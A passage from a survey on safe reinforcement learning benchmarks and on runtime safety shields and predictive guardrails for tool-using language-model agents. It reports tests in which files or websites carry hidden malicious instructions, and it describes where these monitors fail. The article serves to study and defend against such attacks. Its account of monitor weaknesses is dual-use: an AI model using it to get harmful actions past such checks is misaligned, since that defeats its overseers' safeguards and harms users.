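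Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe reinforcement learning methods and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that ignores cost. They trained each method for 500 million steps on each task and level, with ten random seeds. A method counts as safe on a task if its final policy's average cost per episode is below 25. It wins the task if it earns the highest reward of the methods that are safe on that task. Each cell of the table gives a method's number of wins and the percentage of the eight tasks on which it was safe.

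| Method | How it handles cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 1, 25% | 1, 12% | 0, 0% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 0, 88% | 0, 38% | 1, 25% |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a price on cost | 2, 88% | 0, 100% | 0, 100% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the price more responsively | 0, 100% | 0, 50% | 1, 88% |
| PPOSauté | Tells the agent its remaining allowance | 1, 38% | 0, 25% | 0, 12% |
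| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is too high | 2, 62% | 3, 75% | 3, 75% |
| FOCOPS | Limits the expected cost of each policy update | 1, 75% | 2, 88% | 3, 88% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 1, 75% | 2, 62% | 0, 38% |

No method dominates, but P3O and FOCOPS have the most wins, with eight and six respectively. PPOLag (the PPO-Lagrangian of earlier sections) was safe most often, but its rewards were low. On the hardest version of the goal task, it earned a reward of 7, while P3O earned 56 and also stayed within the limit. FOCOPS did well at navigation but hardly learned to walk, earning 877 on the first level of the walker task, compared with 8,974 for PPOLag.

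The safe percentages depend heavily on where the cost limit is set. PPOPID dropped from 100% to 50% at level 2 because it exceeded the limit on four tasks, but its cost on those tasks was never above 26.5. PPO's cost for the speeding humanoid was 1,153 at level 1, and the table counts that as one unsafe task, the same as each of PPOPID's small overruns. FOCOPS earned the most reward of the safety methods on the easiest goal task but was not counted as the winner because its cost of 25.1 was over the limit.

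A method can also win with almost no reward. At level 3, five methods kept the spider's cost within the limit, and P3O won with a reward of 0.1 because none of the others earned more. PPO earned 15.6 but exceeded the limit.

Settings unrelated to safety can also change the ranking. PPO's clipping parameter limits how far the policy changes in one update. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O on the easiest block-pushing task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. FOCOPS, which had led this task, earned about 50 in the same test.

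The number of seeds also affects how precise the scores are. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% of the average score to either side with three seeds, and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it still extended about 30% with ten seeds. Many papers on safe reinforcement learning use five.

### Violations along the way

Final scores don't show how much harm an agent did while it was learning. Tomilin and colleagues therefore also measure how far four of the methods exceeded the limit during training. If $C(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ steps and $\kappa$ is the limit, their measure for a run from $T_0$ to $T_1$ is

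$$\frac{1}{\kappa\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\{C(t)-\kappa,\,0\}\,dt.$$

A score of 0.5 means that the average overshoot was half the allowed cost. P3O learned fastest but had the worst overshoot on every level 1 task where any method exceeded the allowed cost, except circling. On the humanoid task with a speed limit, its average overshoot was more than the allowed cost itself. PPOLag and PPOPID also exceeded the allowed cost on that task during training, though all three methods were within it by the end.

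This measure counts only cost above the limit. A humanoid with a cost of 24 in every 2,000-step episode would have a total cost of 6 million over 500 million steps, but its score would be zero.

### Learning from images

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPOLag, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel images instead of exact positions and distance readings. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four learned a useful policy. PPO ignores safety constraints, so its failure means that the difficulty was with the tasks themselves and not only with safety.

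On the three navigation tasks, every method earned less reward with images from a camera on the robot, and even less with images from an outside camera. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block. Images also made it harder to stay within the cost limit. These agents learned from single frames, which don't show speed. The latent safety filters described earlier use a world model to track what a single image leaves out, but the CRAX results don't include them.

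### The objection to a cost limit

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong object to positive cost limits, such as 25, when a cost represents a collision with a person. No such collision is acceptable, they argue, so a positive limit becomes a setting to tune instead of a description of the problem. They accept positive limits for costs like battery use or wear.

Their own algorithm aims for zero cost. Each update must achieve 75% of the largest cost reduction possible with a small policy change, which leaves some room to increase the reward. CPO, an older method, aims for the full reduction whenever its cost is over the limit. Suppose a door leads to a room with both a goal and a trap. The fastest way to reduce cost may be to stop going through the door, in which case a CPO agent never learns to reach the goal safely.

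Wagner, Kanwar and Ong compared their algorithm with ten others on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of zero for every method. They trained for 20 million steps with five seeds. The table shows the share of episodes without a violation on the five navigation tasks. An asterisk marks a negative average reward, counting episodes with a violation as zero.

| Method | Car, circle | Point, push | Car, push | Point, goal | Car, goal |
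|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 97% | 83%* | 88%* | 88%* | 89%* |
| CPO | 99% | 77%* | 93%* | 86%* | 82%* |
| RCPO | 90% | 84%* | 81%* | 85%* | 77% |
| PCPO | 89% | 79%* | 82%* | 81%* | 77%* |
| CPPO-PID | 91% | 79%* | 72%* | 81%* | 69%* |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 78%* | 89%* | 79% | 75% |
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 79% | 71% | 68% | 66% |
| P3O | 94% | 78% | 76% | 64%* | 52% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 59%* | 65%* | 47% | 45% |
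| FOCOPS | 96% | 66%* | 72% | 34% | 27% |
| CUP | 75% | 67% | 47%* | 15% | 15% |

SB-TRPO was the only method with a positive average reward on every task. Most of the methods that were safer than SB-TRPO on the goal tasks had a negative reward. A robot in these tasks earns reward by getting closer to its target, so one that stood still would have scored higher than these methods did. On the two speed-limit tasks, SB-TRPO avoided violations in 100% and 98% of episodes.

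But even SB-TRPO broke the rule in about a third of the goal episodes. Its average cost on the point robot's goal task was 18, which would count as safe under the usual limit of 25. Since only 32% of episodes had any cost, those episodes must have averaged about 56. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong recommend adding a separate safeguard when the policy is in use.

They also tested the other methods with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, these agents used the extra allowance and became less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety fell.

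Whether a positive cost limit makes sense depends on what the cost measures. In the CRAX walker task, the cost rises the further a foot enters a hazard zone, so a small allowance is reasonable. Tomilin and colleagues made their limit adjustable because some tasks, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, allow no error. Reporting both the average cost and the share of episodes without violations would be useful for both kinds of task.

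### Other results from 2026

Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, combine a learned model with a safety filter. They first train an ensemble of networks on a million recorded transitions to predict how the robot moves. During training on the task, the filter, like PS2-RL's projection layer, makes the smallest change to each action that keeps a safety margin $h$ from shrinking too quickly, in this case by more than a fraction $\alpha$ per step:

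$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t).$$

The filter uses a cautious prediction of $s_{t+1}$ that allows for the model's uncertainty. If no action satisfies the condition, the filter picks the action with the smallest violation it can find.

On three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with speed limits, CAPSULE had fewer violations than TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, all with a cost limit of zero. TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward on the hopping and walking tasks but exceeded the speed limit more often. Narava and colleagues present the results as curves from five seeds and give no exact counts. A robot's own speed is one of the easiest dangers to observe, so these tasks provide little evidence of how well the methods handle dangers that are hard to see.

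*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses a weakness of methods that adjust a penalty on cost. The penalty falls once the policy is within the cost limit, and pursuing reward can then push the policy back over the limit. When a learned cost critic predicts that cost will be too high, *SGPC* samples nearby actions, picks one with a lower predicted cost and trains the policy towards it. The weight on this correction doesn't fall when the policy becomes safe, so the correction applies at full strength if the policy leaves the safe region again.

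The method was tested on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, using 500 episodes per task after training. On the walking task, SAC with the method added earned a reward of 2,831 at an average cost of 1.5, while SAC with an ordinary cost penalty earned 921 at a cost of 27.1. On the point robot's goal task, the method raised the reward from 20.6 to 25.6 and lowered the cost from 21.3 to 12.6.

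That last cost had a standard deviation of 16.7, so some episodes must have exceeded the limit of 25. Costs between 0 and 25 with an average of 12.6 can have a standard deviation of at most 12.5. With a stricter limit of 5, the average cost on this task fell to 1.8 and the reward to 18.7.

### Why a low cost doesn't show that an agent found the danger

PPO never receives the cost signal, so it can't learn which states are unsafe. Yet CRAX counts PPO as safe on two level 1 tasks and ranks it best on one task at each of the first two levels. On those tasks, the behaviour that earned the most reward also happened to stay within the cost limit.

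Caution can have the same effect. If the car from the first section never exceeds speed 1, it can't reach any of its four irrecoverable states. The car would have a perfect safety record even if its safety critic labeled all four as safe. The mistake would matter only if the car later had an incentive to drive faster.

A high cost doesn't prove that detection failed. A critic may correctly flag a dead end, but the policy may still enter it because the penalty is too small or no filter blocks the action.

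To measure detection itself, researchers need a list of the states that are truly unsafe. They can then count *missed dangers*, which are unsafe states that the method calls safe, and *false alarms*, which are safe states that it calls unsafe. (Several papers, including *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), call a missed danger a "false positive".)

Both rates are necessary, because overall accuracy can be high even when a detector misses many of the dangerous states. Suppose a detector flags only the states from which the car must crash on its next move. It misses $(2,3)$, one of the four irrecoverable states, but classifies the other 23 of the 24 states correctly, so its accuracy is 96%. A detector that never raises an alarm would miss all four and still be 83% accurate.

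CRAX, HASARD and Safety-Gymnasium don't include such a list. But several studies have measured detection on problems small enough to solve exactly.

### Detection against an exact answer

*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) tested seven learned models on a simulated car that can steer around circular obstacles. The car has only three state variables, so a grid solver can compute the true safe set for each arrangement of obstacles. The models had to predict that set for new arrangements.

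The table covers nine scene types and a one-second horizon. "Recovered" is the share of the true safe set that the model also classifies as safe. "Collisions" is the share of runs that start from a state the model classifies as safe, follow its safety policy and still hit something.

| Model | Recovered, one obstacle | Recovered, dead-end scenes | Scene types with missed dangers | Highest collision rate |
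|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORN-CBF | 100% | 99.3% | 9 of 9 | 2.7% |
| OCR | 99.9% | 99.2% | 9 of 9 | 1.1% |
| HJRNO | 99.8% | 99.1% | 9 of 9 | 14.6% |
| Template | 99.7% | 98.8% | 6 of 9 | 1.1% |
| PCR+ExactBC | 99.8% | 95.4% | 6 of 9 | 0.6% |
| certFNO | 90.4% | 72.8% | 2 of 9 | 1.2% |
| Jang and Xiao | 99.7% | 96.7% | 0 of 9 | 0% |

The models that recovered the most safe states in the dead-end scenes also missed dangers there. These scenes are hard for the template model, for example, because it scores each obstacle separately and keeps the worst score. In a dead end, the car may be able to avoid any one obstacle but not all of them, and the model then wrongly rates the state as safe. Even a version with exact scores for single obstacles missed dangers in every type of scene with several obstacles.

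Jang and Xiao train their model to label as many states safe as possible, while penalising violations of the reachability equation that would overstate safety, so its remaining errors are mostly false alarms. The training doesn't guarantee this, and the model failed in some scenes with more than six nearby obstacles, where it has to merge obstacles. The method also needs exact equations of motion, so the test measures how well a network can approximate a known answer and doesn't show how well an agent can find dangers from experience.

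*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) comes closer to that problem, because its method has to use 100 noise-free observations to infer how the system moves. In a two-dimensional example where the true safe set is known, the method recovered between 68.3% and 78.8% of that set, depending on one setting, while an earlier method recovered 51.3%. None of the sets the new method produced contained an unsafe state. But this is one small system, and missing a fifth or more of the safe states would restrict an agent considerably.

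*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. An ordinary learned critic classified states near the centre of a hazard as safe. A formally verified version avoided this error, but its safe set was smaller than the true one on a system with an exact solution.

### Detection without an exact answer

Most robots have too many state variables for an exact solution, so researchers check the critic against what happens next. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a worst-margin critic trained on recorded data. At each step, the agent generates 16 candidate actions, discards those the critic classifies as unsafe and takes the most rewarding of the rest. The researchers counted a step as dangerous if a violation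 followed at any later point in the episode.

| Task | Dangerous steps the critic passed as safe | Safe steps the critic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, run | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| Ant, circle | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| Car, circle | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | no violations | 20.3% |
| Ant, speed limit | no violations | 9.2% |

The agent stayed within its cost limit on every benchmark task, including the three where its critic judged between an eighth and a quarter of the dangerous steps to be safe.

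These rates don't measure how well the critic finds irrecoverable states, because the labels, like those in intrinsic fear, depend on what the agent did later. They can mark a survivable state as dangerous, or an irrecoverable state as safe if the episode ends before the car crashes. The procedure also makes misses more likely, since the critic has to wrongly approve only one of the 16 actions for the agent to have an apparently safe choice.

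False-alarm rates have a similar problem. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) checks flagged states by running the learned safety policy from them. A poor policy fails from nearly all of them, so the alarms look justified even where a better policy would have avoided failure.

Feng and colleagues add a statistical test that doesn't require the true safe set. They look for the largest part of a claimed safe set in which, with very high confidence, at most 1% of states lead to a violation under the learned policy. This limits the share of unsafe states accepted as safe, but it can't measure how many safe states the method wrongly rejected.

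Some critics do badly even at the simpler task of predicting whether an episode will end in failure. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), when something disturbed the robot, a critic correctly predicted the outcome of 62% of episodes on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground. A competing fall predictor scored 62% and 55%.

### Different starting knowledge

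The methods in these tests didn't start with the same information.

| Method | What it receives beforehand | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| *SB-TRPO* | Nothing beyond the simulator and its cost signal | Violation-free episodes, final policy |
| Narava and colleagues | A million transitions and a safety margin | Violations and return |
| Keswani and colleagues | Recorded runs with costs, including violations | Cost, return and the critic's errors |
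| Jang and Xiao | Exact equations of motion and obstacle positions | Missed dangers and recovered safe set |

Narava and colleagues give CAPSULE a million recorded transitions, as many as the steps their agent then spends learning the task. The comparison methods receive neither these transitions nor the safety margin, so CAPSULE's lower violation count may come partly from this extra information. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the count also excludes any violations in the recorded data.

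Tests with the same name can differ. FOCOPS earned 73.3 on the level 2 goal task in CRAX and 6.5 on the point robot's level 2 goal task in Safety-Gymnasium. The CRAX task has more goals and a different arrangement of hazards. Its agents also trained 25 times as long, with a cost limit of 25 instead of zero.

These benchmarks also leave out many methods that use a model of the environment. Tomilin and colleagues did not test model-based methods, and Narava and colleagues excluded methods that need known dynamics or a ready-made backup policy. Oh and colleagues compared safety filters with SAC and CPO in Safety-Gymnasium, but they used only two tasks and trained the filters' safety policy separately beforehand. A fairer comparison would give every method the same rules and data and count violations from the first step of data collection.

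## Do the methods work for language-model agents that use tools?

A language-model agent receives a written task and carries it out by calling tools, which are programs that perform actions such as reading files, sending emails or making payments. It reads the result of each call before choosing the next call. Like a robot, it acts step by step and can make a mistake long before the harm appears.

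For these agents, however, the state is the whole transcript of what the agent has read, written and done, rather than a position and a speed. The transcript grows with every step and almost never repeats. Many tool calls also can't be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) catalogued 536 tools and put 115 of them in its least reversible class. *Shields* need a model of the environment and a safety rule that a program can check, and as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a language-model agent typically has neither.

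### Reducing a transcript to a few facts

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, Baheri and Wei (2026) build a small model that discards most of the transcript and keeps only a few yes-or-no facts about the environment, called predicates, which an engineer chooses. In their file-system test, four predicates record whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write there, has confirmation for the change, and has already issued a destructive call. These predicates give 16 possible states, so with six possible calls there are only 96 state-call pairs to consider.

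One of the six calls, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task. The shield lists the calls the agent may make in each state, and HALT is always on the list.

The transition probabilities come from logs of an agent at work. For each pair of state and call, the engineer fixes a number $n$ before looking at the logs, and the algorithm uses exactly the first $n$ recorded outcomes. It then considers every probability distribution whose total difference from the recorded frequencies is at most

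$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}},$$

where $k$ is the number of possible outcomes of the call, $R$ the number of pairs with an uncertain outcome, and $1-\delta$ the required confidence. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and there are 100 such pairs and a confidence of 95%. If the call never did harm in 4,000 recorded uses, the algorithm still allows for a 3.2% chance of harm. After 50 uses it allows for 29%. If the logs contain fewer than $n$ uses, the algorithm allows for any probability at all.

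The risk calculation is a pessimistic form of value iteration. Let $D(s)$ be the permitted calls in state $s$ and $C(s,a)$ the set of distributions that the logs leave open. With $\bar V$ equal to 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT,

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a\in D(s)}\ \max_{q\in C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

This is the risk within $k$ calls if the agent always makes the most dangerous permitted call and the environment is as unfavourable as is consistent with the logs. The algorithm starts by permitting every call in every state. It then forbids one call in one state at a time, preferring calls that are rarely needed for the task, until the risk from the starting state is within the engineer's limit.

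### What the theorem promises

Baheri and Wei prove that, with confidence $1-\delta$, no agent that obeys the shield reaches an unsafe state within $T$ calls with a probability above $\bar V_T(s_0)$. The bound covers every such agent at once, so a company can replace its language model without recomputing anything. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The predicates and the call determine the probabilities of what happens next, and the rest of the transcript adds nothing.
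- Harm is permanent, so an unsafe state stays unsafe.
- Stopping is always possible and always safe.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever agent makes it.
- The engineer has listed every possible outcome of each call, though not its probability.

Assuming that an agent can always stop safely rules out dead ends by definition, because such an agent is never in an irrecoverable state. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that edits files, but less so for one that has taken a hospital's booking system offline to update it.

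The assumption about the predicates is the hardest to check. Baheri and Wei test whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state and call are known. In the file-system experiment, their test found no such dependence for any of 15 state-call pairs. When they deleted the confirmation predicate, it found one for four of seven pairs, so it can catch a missing fact. But it can't prove that no fact is missing, because it examines only pairs that appear in the logs and only one kind of dependence.

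Even a small violation can raise the bound substantially. If the true outcome probabilities for a given state and call differ by a total of up to $\eta$ between transcripts, the bound rises by up to $T\eta/2$. The largest difference measured in the file-system test was $\eta = 0.08$, which could raise the bound for a task of ten calls by 40 percentage points, when the risk limit is only 5%. The measured difference was no larger than chance would produce, but the example shows how precisely the predicates have to capture the environment.

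### Results in the sandbox

Baheri and Wei tested the guarantee in a grid world where they could compute the true risk. They built shields from 100 independent sets of logs, and the true worst-case risk never exceeded the certified risk. With 12,000 logged episodes, the true worst-case risk averaged 0.8%, far below the certified 7.4%.

The file-system sandbox is closer to a real application. The agent has to get confirmation and then make an authorised change to a production system. It does harm if it gives itself access before confirmation and then writes or deletes, or if it deletes something elsewhere and then sends a message. The logs came from a scripted agent that never carried out either sequence.

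Baheri and Wei tested the same shield on seven controllers: the scripted agent and three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, each at two randomness settings. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden malicious instruction. Between 0% and 84.7% of a controller's episodes ended in harm without the shield, but none of the 1,050 episodes did with it. The table shows the controllers at the less random setting, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

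| Controller | Harm, no shield | Harm, shield | Task done, no shield | Task done, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The 3B model improved because the shield lets an agent try again after a blocked call and halts it only at the fourth blocked call in a row. This model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation. When the shield blocked the change, the model went back and asked. The smallest model kept proposing the forbidden call until the shield halted it.

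These are small models from 2024, and far more capable ones now exist. The theorem doesn't depend on how capable the model is, but a stronger agent may find ways to do harm that the predicates don't record.

### A hazard that the logs never showed

Baheri and Wei built four other shields from the same logs and tested each with an adversarial controller, which does as much harm as the shield allows.

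| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimated probabilities | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The logs contain no harm because the scripted agent never took either harmful route. A shield that treats the estimated model as exact therefore gives harm a probability of zero. It blocks nothing, certifies zero risk and lets the adversary do harm in every run. More logs from the same agent wouldn't help. Baheri and Wei's shield assumes the worst case for any call it has too little data on, and blocks the call if harm is among the listed outcomes.

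But although the hazard was missing from the logs, the engineer had already defined the harmful state and listed which calls might lead towards it. Given that list, the strict backward algorithm from the second section could also have produced a shield with zero risk, without using any probabilities. The logs matter more when every useful call carries some risk, as in the grid world, where moves can slip. There the shield forbade about half of all state-move pairs.

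### Who writes the list

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) try to automate the engineer's part in *MENTOR*. They start from a written manual, such as a company's rules for booking travel. One language model translates the manual into temporal logic, a second writes test cases, and a third settles disagreements between the translation and the tests. A program then works out which tool calls break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable, much as the backward algorithm finds dead ends. The shield also suggests a call that would make progress. In tests covering eight domains, small open models with the shield followed the manual better than commercial models without it. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that a translation that agrees with the test cases could still miss a requirement.

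*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead uses handwritten descriptions of how to reverse each tool's effects, and blocks any call whose effects can't be adequately reversed. This raised the average task reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain, and often lowered it for stronger agents. Reward doesn't directly measure prevented harm, so the test doesn't show how much the blocking improved safety.

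People may also disagree about such lists. In *Can You Undo It?*, one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the catalogue's reversibility ratings with AI assistance, and only 75 matched the draft. Most of the others were higher, partly because the reviewer made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

### Asking a language model what will happen

A language model can already roughly predict what happens when someone deletes a log or changes a setting. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses one as a world model, so nobody has to list predicates or outcomes. In its example, an agent upgrades the computer's shared copy of Python to get one project running. The project works, but other programs that relied on the old version break.

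Before each action, the SafePred model receives the current screen contents, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a set of written safety policies. It then does three things:

1. It describes in words what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether it creates an obstacle that the agent can't reverse.
2. It lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
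3. If the score is too high, it explains the problem, and the agent revises both its action and its plan.

The model doesn't simulate the later steps one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable when a screen can change unexpectedly.

The tests of SafePred used GPT-4o as the agent on two benchmarks. OS-Harm covers desktop tasks, and WASP covers websites that contain malicious instructions. A language model judged whether the agent had complied with the policies.

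| Benchmark | Guardrail | Complied with policies | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | None | 87.0% | 22.0% |
| | SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP | None | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| | SafePred | 97.6% | 97.6% |

On OS-Harm, SafePred used nearly twice as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as the unguarded agent and took about three times as long.

Most of the improvement concerned immediate risks. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks, such as insecure code or a password stored in plain text. The agent complied with the policies in 41 of these tasks without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. A general safety prompt also achieved 44, but the agent then completed only one task. *SafePred* reports a success rate of 35.0% on these long-term tasks, the same as its overall rate, but its other figures imply 11 successes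 out of 44 (25%), compared with 10 without a guardrail. With so few violations to prevent, the benchmark was a weak test of whether predicting distant consequences helps. Chen and colleagues note that existing benchmarks rarely include delayed harm.

### More prediction, but not steadily more safety

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction but were free to ignore it, and agents behind a gate that blocked any action predicted to turn out badly. The study tested four models in two environments, office-style digital workflows and simulated household tasks. The table gives a safety score from 0 to 100 for the workflows and the share of household tasks that the agent verifiably completed safely.

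| Acting model | Workflows: none | Advice | Gate | Household: none | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

The gate raised the workflow score for all four models, but it improved household safety for only one. In the workflows, it lowered task completion for three of the four models, by up to eight points, and agents with the gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as agents without predictions. Advice had no consistent effect. The smaller differences may be noise, because GPT-5.6-Terra's safe completions in the household tasks fell by 5.5 points when it had the option to ask for predictions, even though it never asked for one.

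The forecasts were part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues had seven models predict which actions in recorded runs would violate a rule. Several models found a much smaller share of later violations than of violations in the immediate action, even where their overall accuracy stayed fairly high.

Better predictions might not be enough, though. In the workflows with Qwen3.5-27B, Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor with a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment where they ran each proposed action and checked the result. The safety score was 84.7, no better than the 85.1 with the predictor. Knowing the actual result of one action doesn't keep the agent from choosing a harmful one later.

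They also kept the predictor's verdict but replaced its explanation with irrelevant text. The safety score rose to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Because the gate still received the original verdict, this mainly suggests that blocking keeps the agent safe and that the explanation helps it finish its work. Zhao and colleagues instead take it as evidence that agents don't use the content of predictions faithfully. When they reversed the verdicts as well, the safety score was 90.1, but task completion was only 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule.

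### Judging one action at a time

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests whether a guardrail can recognise a dangerous action when the user's request is harmless. For example, a user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history. Deleting all the browser history is quicker and completes the task, but it also destroys data that the user never mentioned and the agent should keep.

Their first test contains 324 single actions, which people labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best of four guardrails, based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% correctly. It made no mistakes on actions from ordinary computer tasks. On 58 actions from tasks with an added hazard, like the browser history, it labelled only half correctly, while always answering "allowed" would have scored 53%.

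The second test used 45 complete tasks of this kind, each with a safe way to finish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent.

| | Finished safely | Finished unsafely | Stopped by guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 62.2% | 37.8% | – |
| Best guardrail | 62.2% | 33.3% | 4.4% |

Of the 17 unsafe runs, the guardrail made one safe, stopped another and left 15 unsafe. It also stopped a run that had been safe. The guardrail judged each action from the current screen without predicting later consequences, so the test doesn't show how well SafePred would have worked. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may detect more hazards. The hazards were fairly simple, since a program could detect each one afterwards by inspecting files, permissions or settings.

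### Harm outside the software

Some harm leaves no such trace. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, it can delete its own copy of the message, but the recipient may already have read the file. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if backups exist. A shield can still block the email if a predicate records that the file is confidential and the address is external, but the shield can't infer from the file system that the contents would embarrass someone.

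Unsafe states are even harder to detect in conversation. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a user who tells a mental-health agent that nobody would care if they disappeared. The agent kindly suggests getting some rest. This reply breaks no obvious rule, but it may leave the user in greater danger later in the conversation.

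Ramnauth and colleagues treat a conversation as a path that should stay within a safe set, and add an observer that checks each reply before the user sees it. The observer scores features such as the user's frustration and the reply's empathy, some of them over several turns. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. They don't claim an absolute guarantee, because people choose the features and the scores only approximate the state of the conversation. A backward algorithm could search such a model of the conversation for dead ends, but it would have only another model's numerical estimate of the user's distress.
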